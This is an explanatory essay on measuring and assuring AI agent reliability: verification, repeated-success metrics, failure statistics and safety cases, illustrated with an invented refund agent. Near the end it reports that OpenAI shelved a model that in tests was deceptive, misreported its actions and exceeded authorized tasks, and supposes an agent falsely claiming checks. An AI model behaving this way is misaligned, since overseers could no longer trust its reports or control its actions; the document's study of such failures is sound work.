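| Steer a small drone | 275 | The drone settles back into stable flight |
| Classify a sentence that a language model has turned into numbers | About 4,000 | Paraphrases get the same label |
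| Advise aircraft on turns to avoid a collision | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice hold over ranges of flight conditions |
| Label small pictures with a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of 1 step in 255 to every colour value |
| Estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays in range, or moves the right way as readings change |
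| Label photographs | 138 million | The label survives small changes to between one pixel and all of them |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. This 94 per cent success rate applies to problems that people chose for a competition. The winning team itself proposed seven of the problem sets, though it removed easy cases from some of them. The largest network appeared in only 18 problems. It may be possible to certify larger networks. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites LipNeXt, a method that reportedly scales to a billion parameters by limiting how fast a network's output can change.

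Certified training doesn't remove the computing problem either. Ladner and colleagues report that, on six networks trained this way, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 proofs within the limit of 1,000 seconds per proof.

Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and one did so 955 times, largely because of a last-minute bug. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition has no such check when a program claims that a property holds. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. This would be particularly useful for Vibecheck, the second-place program, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) instead proves the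 verifier itself correct, but that verifier handles only small networks.

Even a correct proof may not apply exactly to the network in use. Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, and the result can depend on the order in which a chip adds them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) therefore concludes that common verification methods don't give a dependable guarantee for deployed networks in general. The drone problem has a similar gap, because the proof uses a second neural network to approximate how the drone flies.

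### What anyone has proved about language models

In the competition's sentence classifier, a language model turns each sentence into numbers, and a separate network with 128 hidden units classifies the sentence from those numbers, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The proof covers only this small network. The researchers generated paraphrases of a sentence and drew the smallest box that contained the paraphrases' numbers. A verifier then tried to prove that the network gives every point in the box the right label. A paraphrase that nobody generated could still fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

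*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of attention in the first two of the twelve layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Attention is the operation that sets how much each word influences the others. In the second layer, the method succeeded in 47.9 per cent of the cases tried when the inputs could change by only 0.001. Proofs about everything a current language model might do are still a research goal. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes to work towards them by relating language models to simpler machines that mathematicians understand better.

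Researchers can prove more about a large model if they fix the prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the same prompt can lead to many replies. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores these replies as a tree, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and checks each finished reply against a rule. Suppose the refund agent's checked replies that keep an address private account for 93 per cent of the total probability, and those that disclose it account for 1 per cent. The remaining 6 per cent is unchecked, so the chance that the agent keeps the address private is certainly between 93 and 99 per cent.

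The researchers applied this to five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, using rules against leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic language. They called a prompt risky if the model had more than a 10 per cent chance of giving a reply that broke the rule. For the largest model, they proved that 155 of 300 coding prompts were risky and 25 were safe, while 120 remained undecided. Many of the prompts were written to provoke bad replies. Verifying a prompt took about two minutes.

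A "safe" prompt under this definition could still produce a bad reply one time in ten, and no retailer would accept that rate for leaked addresses. The replies were at most 32 tokens long, and the computation needed grows quickly with length, so a refund conversation with a dozen tool calls is far too long for the method. The method also needs the model's full next-token probabilities, so a retailer that rents its model would have to ask the supplier to run the check.

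### The limit set by the specification

A proof also needs a precise specification, which Kohli considered the harder part. He told Wiblin and Harris that if he could write a concept as an equation, he could check whether the network was consistent with it. Without an equation, he would have nothing to verify the network against.

This helps explain why so many of the competition's problems involve checking whether a label stays the same when a picture changes slightly. The property is easy to write down, but it covers only pictures very close to the test pictures. A proof for 10,000 test pictures doesn't apply to the one a camera takes tomorrow, or to a picture that has changed in some other way, such as one of a road sign half covered by snow.

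Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so they rely on substitutes such as a classifier's toxicity score. Their guarantees are only as good as those substitutes. It is easy to write a formula requiring that the refund agent never pay more than the customer paid, but hard to write one requiring that it recognise damage as experienced staff would.

### Where proof is practical

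Small controllers are good candidates for proof because they have few inputs and engineers can often state exactly what the controllers must do. The collision-avoidance networks in the competition have five inputs and 300 units each. Some of the original proofs took days or never finished, whereas the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each. Another problem set covers controllers with two to six inputs and requires a proof over every state within fixed limits, which is much more useful than a proof that covers only inputs close to one example.

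For systems built on large language models, proving properties of the ordinary code around the model is usually more practical than proving properties of the model itself. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) observes that guarantees at this scale mostly concern the surrounding software, samples of prompts or records of actions, rather than the model's worst-case behaviour. One example it gives is monitoring programs that enforce explicit rules about what an agent may do.

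The retailer's payment system could keep a running total of refunds for each order and reject any refund that would take the total above the price paid. The total starts at zero, which is within the limit. An accepted refund keeps it within the limit because the system checks before paying, and a rejected refund leaves it unchanged. This proves that the total stays within the limit after any sequence of requests, even if the language model writes nonsense or a customer tricks it.

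The proof assumes that the system handles one payment per order at a time. If two requests arrive together, both might read the old total and pass the check, so the engineers have to rule this out too. The proof also assumes that the recorded price is correct. It doesn't cover whether the customer was owed a refund, so engineers still have to test that.

Proving properties of ordinary code used to require a lot of specialist work, but language models may reduce it. In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) study systems that pair a language model with a formal verification tool. The model can propose a specification or a repair, and the tool checks the result, so it can catch the model's mistakes. Someone who knows the refund business still has to read the specification and confirm that it matches what the retailer wants.

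## Measuring how often the system fails

Nobody can prove that the refund agent recognises damage the way experienced staff would, so engineers have to measure how often it gets this wrong. The simplest measure is average accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again on the same request, and it depends on which requests the testers chose.

### Average accuracy and repeated success

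Suppose Agent A succeeds 90 per cent of the time on every request. If a tester gives it the same request eight times, the chance that it succeeds every time is 0.9 to the power of 8, or 43 per cent. Agent B always succeeds on half the requests and succeeds 80 per cent of the time on the rest. Its average is also 90 per cent, but it succeeds on all eight attempts for 58 per cent of requests. Agent C always fails on one request in ten and never fails on the others, so it scores 90 per cent on both measures.

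The measure that separates these agents is all-of-k success:

all-of-k success = average of pᵏ over all tasks

Here p is the agent's chance of succeeding on a task, and k is the number of attempts. The retailer would do best with Agent C, because staff could find out which requests it fails on and handle those themselves. With Agent A, two customers with identical cracked kettles could get different decisions, and nobody could predict which customer would get the wrong one.

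An agent's average accuracy, rather than its all-of-k success, is enough to predict how long it will go without a failure, provided that the test requests resemble the real ones and failures are independent. Each of the three agents has a 90 per cent chance of success on a randomly chosen request, so each has the same 43 per cent chance of serving eight different customers without a failure.

Testers have to estimate all-of-k success from a limited number of attempts. If an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts at a task, one way to estimate its chance of succeeding in all of eight attempts is to raise 0.9 to the power of 8, which gives 43 per cent, but this method gives answers that are too high on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes an unbiased alternative, which is to calculate the chance that eight of the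 20 attempts, picked at random, include neither failure. This is 12/20 × 11/19, or about 35 per cent.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models completed 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Each model attempted each task 20 times, with a language model playing the customer. Software then checked the company's records, so a model failed if it paid the right refund but also changed somebody else's order. The scores below date from about September 2026.

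| Model | Success on a single attempt | Tasks completed in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Kimi-K3 trails Claude Opus 5 by 9 points in success rate on a single attempt, but by 30 points in the share of tasks completed on all 20 attempts. If Claude's chance of success had been 66.5 per cent on every task, it would have succeeded on all 20 attempts for only about one task in 3,500. It did so far more often, so its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks, which makes them easier to plan around. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4 per cent of the tasks at least once, so it can do most of this work, but not dependably. Retrying helps only if somebody can tell which attempt was right and the wrong attempts did no lasting damage.

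The tasks are synthetic and the simulated customers are cooperative, so the percentages won't apply to a real shop. There will probably still be a gap between how often the system succeeds once and how often it succeeds repeatedly, although the size of the gap may differ.

### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

Repeatability is one part of a broader scheme in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The paper takes four dimensions of reliability from the way engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, and turns them into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

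| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of attempts that succeeded |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | How similar the types of action are from one attempt to the next |
| Consistency | Order of actions | How few changes would turn one attempt's sequence into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | How little the cost and time vary between attempts |
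| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio when field names and date formats change |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio when the instructions are in different words |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Take every pair of one success and one failure: the share in which the agent was more confident about the success |
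| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, among tasks with a violation |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average would hide rare disasters.

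The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, calculations and reading files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the model's deliberate randomness switched off where possible. The researchers also reworded each task five ways, injected faults, changed data formats and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged safety.

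Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, while overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the researchers publish their results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. As of November 2026, the tracker did not cover Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

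Recent models break fewer rules than older ones, and their stated confidence matches their success rates better. But outcome consistency remains low, and smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tend to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. On τ-bench, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund.

The discrimination scores matter most for a retailer that wants staff to check only the doubtful cases. Guessing would give a score of 0.5, and the best score was 0.75. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0 per cent, scored 0.54, so asking such an agent how sure it was of each refund would hardly help staff decide which ones to check.

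### Objections to the measures

The claim that reliability improved less than accuracy depends partly on the scales used to measure them. Overall reliability on the tracker ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, and accuracy from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent. Robustness scores are already between 0.84 and 0.99, so they have little room to rise.

The Brier score depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues also describe their measures as independent of it. An agent that always reports 90 per cent confidence scores 0.83 if it succeeds 80 per cent of the time and 0.43 if it succeeds 30 per cent of the time, although its confidence is equally uninformative in both cases. In the tracker's figures, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, so more accurate agents were generally more reliable by this measure. The separate findings about outcome consistency and discrimination are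 more convincing than the comparison of the two trends.

Outcome consistency can also give unexpected scores. A task with four successes in five attempts scores only 0.36. An agent that succeeds at random half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five attempts can't split evenly. The least accurate agent on the tracker scored 0.80, presumably because it failed most tasks every time. The formula in the original preprint was worse because it gave zero to any task with mixed results. Outside readers found the mistake, and the researchers corrected it.

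The near-perfect scores for handling faults probably reflect an easy test. In the published pseudocode, a fault begins in 20 per cent of tool calls, but the testing software then retries up to three times, with a 30, then 50, then 70 per cent chance of recovery. The agent would therefore meet a fault in only about 2 per cent of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Iannillo and colleagues, who injected mostly permanent faults, saw scores fall by more than half.

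Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow sample, that they tried only one set of surrounding software on each, and that a language model is an imperfect judge of safety. They agree that a perfectly accurate agent would be reliable, but respond that current agents are far from perfect and that, at equal accuracy, it matters whether failures are predictable. They also accept that consistency is undesirable in some work, such as brainstorming, so users can leave out measures that don't suit their purpose. A refund agent's decisions should be consistent, though it could reasonably take its steps in a different order.

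None of the twelve measures is reliability in the classical sense, which is a probability. Rabanser and colleagues think that probability is not yet well defined for general-purpose agents, because nobody has settled what counts as failure, what users will ask or what conditions the agent will meet. The retailer's agent has a much narrower job. The retailer has already defined failure and the operating envelope, and it can find out what customers ask.

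### Operational profiles

Software engineers use the operational profile, the mix of requests a system receives, to turn separate test results into a forecast:

overall failure rate = sum of (share of requests × failure rate) over all kinds of request

The invented example below uses the same agent throughout.

| Kind of request | Failure rate | Share of test set | Share in an ordinary week | Share after Christmas |
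|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods | 0.5% | one third | 80% | 60% |
| Change of mind | 2% | one third | 15% | 15% |
| Gift without a receipt | 12% | one third | 5% | 25% |
| Overall failure rate | | 4.8% | 1.3% | 3.6% |

The failure rate nearly triples after Christmas, even though nobody has changed the agent. This is why Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues object to using benchmark scores as reliability estimates. A benchmark's designers choose its mix of tasks, which may be nothing like the mix in use.

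The retailer can take its profile from last year's messages. Because gift requests cause nearly half the failures in an ordinary week, it should still test far more of them than their 5 per cent share, then weight the results by the real shares when it calculates the total. The profile will shift once the agent is in use. If refunds become instant, more people may ask for them, including some who broke the kettle themselves.

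### Error bars and clustered results

A measured failure rate also needs an error bar, a range that allows for chance. The usual 95 per cent range extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. If an agent fails on 100 of 1,000 independent requests, its measured failure rate is 10 per cent, the standard error is about 0.95 percentage points, and the range is roughly 8 to 12 per cent.

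Repeated attempts at the same request are not independent evidence about other requests. Milletarì and Kundu show the effect with a simulation of 20 tasks attempted 20 times each. The average success rate was 48 per cent. Treating the 400 results as separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure is 7.3 points, nearly three times as large. Their formula is:

variance of the average = (variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p) ÷ attempts per task) ÷ number of tasks

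The standard error is the square root of this variance. More attempts per task shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. For Agent B, the two quantities are 0.01 and 0.08. If the retailer can run 1,000 attempts, trying 1,000 requests once each gives a standard error of 0.95 points, and trying 50 requests 20 times each gives 1.7 points. One attempt per request is therefore best for measuring the average, but it can't show whether the agent would succeed twice on the same request. A sensible plan would use most of the attempts on new requests and repeat a smaller sample.

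By the same formula, if an agent succeeds 70 per cent of the time on the 26 τ-bench tasks, with five attempts at each, its success rate has a standard error of between 4 and 9 percentage points. Small differences between models in that study are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Similar test requests cause the same problem. Suppose a tester generates 1,000 complaints from 50 templates, 20 from each, and the results within each template have a correlation of 0.5. Under the formula used for the effective number of votes on a panel of AI judges, the 20 complaints from each template count as 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9 independent requests. The 1,000 complaints are therefore equivalent to about 95 independent requests. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe work at Anthropic by Miller, who recommends standard errors that account for such clusters.

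Comparing two agents on one benchmark takes more runs than most people expect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the standard approximation is:

runs of each agent ≈ 16 × (s ÷ d)²

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that the standard deviation of an agent's score between runs is typically 1.5 points, where a run is one pass through the whole benchmark. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36.

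*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that detecting the benefit of one model upgrade in coding agents takes about 21 runs of each version, and that distinguishing between agents on the same model takes roughly 39 to 113. The ranking of the agents reversed when the model changed, so a score applies only to a particular pairing of agent and model. The gains also shrank by two thirds on data from a later year than the agents had tuned on, which more runs on the original data would not have revealed.

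### How many clean trials a claim needs

When an agent has not failed in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when f is about 3/n. The ordinary formula for the standard error is misleading here because it gives zero, which would suggest that the agent can never fail.

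| Claim about the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time at 10,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 43 minutes |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7 hours |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 300 days |
| Below 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 8 years |

The retailer can test a claim about ordinary mistakes in an afternoon if it can generate realistic requests and grade the results quickly enough. Testing a claim that the agent leaks customers' addresses less than once in 10 million requests would take eight years, which is too long because the agent, its prompt and the shop's products will all have changed well before then.

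Even a good agent can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. The retailer could allow for one failure, but would then need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim. It should choose the number of trials and the number of failures allowed before testing starts, because a tester who keeps adding trials until the result looks acceptable will sometimes approve an agent that fails more often than the limit allows.

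The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they follow the operational profile, and that somebody notices every failure. If a model grader catches only 75 per cent of failures, the retailer needs 4,000 trials with no detected failures instead of 3,000. If none of the 1,000 templated complaints produced a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3 per cent (3/95), ten times the 0.3 per cent calculated from the raw count. Testers also have to restart the count after any change that could affect the results, including a repair.

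### Butler and Finelli's argument

Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one machine running day and night, or 34 years for ten thousand machines. Butler and Finelli concluded in 1993 that testing cannot show that life-critical software is anywhere near this reliable.

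Butler and Finelli also rejected two ways around the problem. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the falling failure rate as engineers repair faults, then extend the curve into the future, but they still require an impractical amount of testing to support claims about extremely rare failures. N-version programming doesn't help either, because the versions' shared failures are also too rare to measure. Butler and Finelli concluded only that tests can't show how reliable such software is, not that it is unreliable.

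Not every system needs to be so reliable. A retailer can tolerate one wrong refund in every 1,000 requests, and the table above shows that it can test for that rate. But address leaks, and failures of the software in a self-driving car, have to be much rarer.

Another reply is that engineers rarely start from complete ignorance. They know how the system was built and what they have proved about it, and Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with test results. Without such knowledge, testing supports only modest forecasts. If an engineer initially considers every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, after n failure-free trials she should give only about an even chance that the next n will also pass without a failure.

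Prior knowledge can support a much stronger claim, but the claim then depends heavily on that knowledge. Suppose two engineers each think there is a 50 per cent chance that an access check has no faults, and it then passes 3,000 trials. One believes that if the check is faulty, all failure rates are equally likely, so she becomes 99.97 per cent sure that it is faultless. The other believes that a faulty check would fail on one request in a million. Such a check would almost certainly pass 3,000 trials too, so he remains about 50 per cent sure, and the trials can't show which of them is right.

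Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues deal with this by starting from a set of plausible beliefs and reporting the range of conclusions those beliefs lead to. This is more honest than choosing one engineer's view, but for very rare failures the range may be too wide to be useful. Butler and Finelli's argument therefore still holds when tests are the only evidence.

The most practical response is to reduce what the tests have to show. If access rules written in ordinary code let the agent open only the current customer's record, the retailer needs good evidence that those rules work, instead of 30 million test conversations with the language model.

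### Counts, rates and extra variance

Records from real use cover far more use than tests before release, but they are easy to misread. Pan and colleagues show this with reports from companies that tested self-driving cars on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The data are too old for judging today's cars, but they still illustrate the method. The reports count disengagements, which are occasions when a car left self-driving mode, and most of these were not crashes.

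The mileage figures below follow from the published counts and rates. The ranges in the last column allow for the extra variance explained below.

| Company | Disengagements | Approximate miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in the rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.7 million | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.3 million | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
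| Pony AI | 43 | 190,000 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove by far the most miles. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements, but its rate was seven times Waymo's.

To find out whether the cars were improving, Pan and colleagues fitted this model to each company's monthly figures:

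expected disengagements in a month = miles driven × exp(a + b × month number)

The constant a sets the starting rate, and b sets how fast the rate changes. If b is negative, the rate per mile is falling. Waymo's estimate for b was −0.021, a fall of about 2 per cent a month, which would add up to nearly 40 per cent over the two years.

The simplest version of the model assumes a Poisson distribution, in which events occur independently and the variance of a count equals its average. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month, so a month's count should typically differ from the average by about three, the square root of nine. Under this assumption, the standard error of b is 0.011, and the 95 per cent range for the monthly change is −4.2 to +0.1 per cent. The range barely includes zero, so this is borderline evidence of improvement.

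But Waymo's monthly counts varied more than they would under a Poisson distribution, which statisticians call overdispersion. Pan and colleagues measured it by squaring the gap between the actual and expected count for each month, dividing by the expected count, and averaging the results with a small correction for the number of quantities they had estimated. The result is about 1 for a Poisson distribution, and it was 2.03 for Waymo. Overdispersion can happen when disengagements cluster, for example because a company moves its cars to harder routes for a month.

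Clustered events provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, so the standard error has to be multiplied by the square root of 2.03, which raises it from 0.011 to 0.016. The range for the monthly change then runs from a 5.1 per cent fall to a 1.0 per cent rise. Waymo's cars may still have been getting better, but the apparent improvement could easily be chance, and Pan and colleagues recommend continued monitoring rather than claiming progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remain clear after the same correction.

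The correction widens the error bars but doesn't account for why the counts vary, and the model leaves out differences between vehicles. Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of danger. A cautious driver may take over when nothing is wrong, and a car can do something hazardous without anyone taking over. A falling rate could therefore result from better software, easier routes or more relaxed drivers.

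The retailer would face similar problems with customers' complaints. In an invented example, it receives 24 complaints about wrong refusals from 450,000 requests in December, and 15 from 200,000 in February. The count falls by more than a third, but the rate rises from 5.3 to 7.5 per 100,000 requests. With so few complaints, the rise could be due to chance even if they followed a Poisson distribution, and chance would be a more plausible explanation if a single faulty batch of kettles caused several of them.

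## Releasing in stages, monitoring and repairing

The retailer can't collect complaints about an agent it hasn't released, so it has to decide whether to release the agent based on test results, a proof about refund totals, and a list of hazards that nobody has fully removed. No score can settle whether this evidence is enough. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers explain why they think their evidence is enough in a document called a safety case, and somebody with authority accepts or rejects it.

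### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Each claim is a statement about how the system will behave, and the evidence is what somebody has observed or proved. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

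One claim for the refund agent might be that it never gives a customer's home address to anyone else. The argument is that the agent can repeat only what it can read, and access rules in ordinary code let it open only the logged-in customer's record. The evidence is tests of those rules and 500 red-team attempts that produced no address. By the rule of three, the 500 attempts alone would show only that such attacks succeed less than 0.6 per cent of the time, so the access rules matter much more.

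Writing the argument down also exposes a gap, because the argument holds only if the person logged in is the customer. If a former partner logs in with her password, every part works as described but the wrong person gets her address. The retailer could close the gap by never letting the agent display a full address.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) is an early argument that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The paper leaves out businesses that build products on those models. A supplier's safety case would not cover the retailer's documents, tools and payment limits, so the retailer has to write its own.

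### A reliability case for the refund agent

Pan and colleagues recommend writing a similar document, a reliability case, before giving a system more autonomy. It covers both whether the system does its job and whether it avoids harm. They fill one in for the self-driving cars on California roads. The table below uses their headings for the refund agent, and all the details in it are invented.

| Heading | The retailer's case | Evidence |
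|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Decide refund requests, pay what is due and refer the cases on the referral list | Returns policy; requirements from staff, customers and sellers |
| Operating envelope | Messages in English from logged-in customers about orders in the database; refunds up to $100; a working payment system | Last year's messages; a record of the exact model, prompt, documents and tools |
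| Failure definition | The written definition, with needless referrals counted separately | Two employees graded the same 50 conversations and agreed on 48 |
| Metrics | At most 0.5% of requests fail, with separate limits for severe failures | 10 failures in 4,000 test requests, or 0.25% (95% range 0.12 to 0.46%) |
| Testing | The agent copes with faults and attacks | No second payment in 200 trials with a lost reply; no address disclosed in 500 attempts |
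| Monitoring | Staff grade 100 random conversations a day; a circuit breaker can suspend payments | In a rehearsal, the breaker stopped a planted fault within four minutes |
| Limits and renewal | The case excludes the weeks after Christmas and expires in part after any change | A list of open hazards, with the name of the manager who accepted each one |

The 4,000 test requests matched the mix in an ordinary week, so the last row excludes the weeks after Christmas. If the retailer wants the agent to handle the January rush of unwanted gifts, it needs more tests with January's mix.

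### Confirmation and challenge

The people who write a safety case usually want to release the system, and their task is to show that it is safe. Leveson has criticised safety cases because people who set out to support a conclusion tend to find evidence for it and explain away evidence against it. She thinks analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

A British accident supports her view. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with some thirty years of service was safe anyway.

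The usual remedy is an independent challenger, someone who gains nothing from the release. She receives the case, a working copy of the system and enough time to look for ways each claim could be false. At the retailer, she might be the one who thinks of the former partner's password. A challenger who shares the team's assumptions will miss the same hazards, so a fraud investigator may be a better choice than another engineer. She should report to someone other than the project's manager, and her objections should stay in the file with the answers. It also helps if the team writes down, before testing, which results would delay the release.

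### OpenAI's decisions in autumn 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, addresses safety during training, long before release. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards good results. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

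The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would check training data both by hand and with AI agents, and penalise models that exploit flaws in the tasks. They would track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and block further progress past set limits. The programs that grade a model's work would not have access to its step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide that reasoning from monitors. Developers would also keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can overwrite. The guidelines cover only this type of training, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

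The guidelines include independent challenge, in which people record their dissent and imagine in advance how a run might go wrong. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist have to approve the run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, says he would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff. He thinks the full list would greatly improve on current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He has a point, because a list of good practices contains no argument that they are enough, though OpenAI describes them only as a start.

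On the same day, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorized tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

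The model had improved in other ways. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it was less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against unauthorised behaviour. The retailer could face the same choice with a version of its agent that settles more cases without help but sometimes falsely reports that it has checked a courier's record. That version might well have a higher average success rate, which could hide the false reports, so the retailer needs to set a separate minimum for each important measure.

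OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before it enters the next stage. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it is less sure how the model will behave. As access widens, it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself, so outsiders have little more than its own account.

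OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that every company show it has adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to pass a set level of capability. They left open how anyone would enforce this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### What the law asks for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach and consistently maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Owotogbe and colleagues note that providers who breach their obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The National Law Review reported that an amendment, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028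 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A refund agent probably falls into neither group.

A provider has to explain why its level of robustness is "appropriate" for the use, since the term sets no numerical threshold, and a reliability case is a convenient place to do so. Illinois has also adopted an audit requirement. Besides repeating the tests, an auditor judges whether all the evidence is adequate for the claim and states the limits of her conclusion. Her judgement depends on her access. If she can only send the agent messages, she sees its replies but not the training data, the failed tests or the list of open hazards.

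NIST has published a draft method called TEVV-Athlon (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation). Pan and colleagues summarise its four stages: state the objectives, build evaluations that fit the setting, apply the measurements, and question the resulting evidence. In the last stage, the retailer could check whether its graders agreed and whether the test requests resembled real ones.

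### Error budgets

An error budget is the number of failures a team accepts in a period before it stops making changes and gives priority to repairs. If the retailer's target is 99.5 per cent success and the agent handles 300,000 requests a month, the budget is 1,500 failures, or 50 a day. While failures stay within the budget, the team may edit the prompt or try a new model. Once the budget runs out, the team may only make repairs until the next month. Agreeing on this rule in advance settles what would otherwise be a weekly dispute between the people who want new features and those who answer complaints.

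The agent that failed on 1.3 per cent of requests in an ordinary week would use up this budget in less than 12 days. Gifts without a receipt caused nearly half of those failures. If staff took over all such requests, they would have 500 more cases a day, and the agent would still fail on 0.7 per cent of all requests, which is too many. The team would also have to cut the failure rate for customers who have changed their minds from 2 per cent to below 0.7 per cent.

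Severe failures need their own, much smaller budgets. The figures below are invented.

| Severity | Example | Monthly budget | Response when it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal or negligible | The customer has to send a photograph twice | 1,500 | Stop changes and repair the commonest faults |
| Critical | The agent pays twice | 30 | Staff confirm every payment |
| Catastrophic | The agent discloses a home address | 0 | Suspend the agent |

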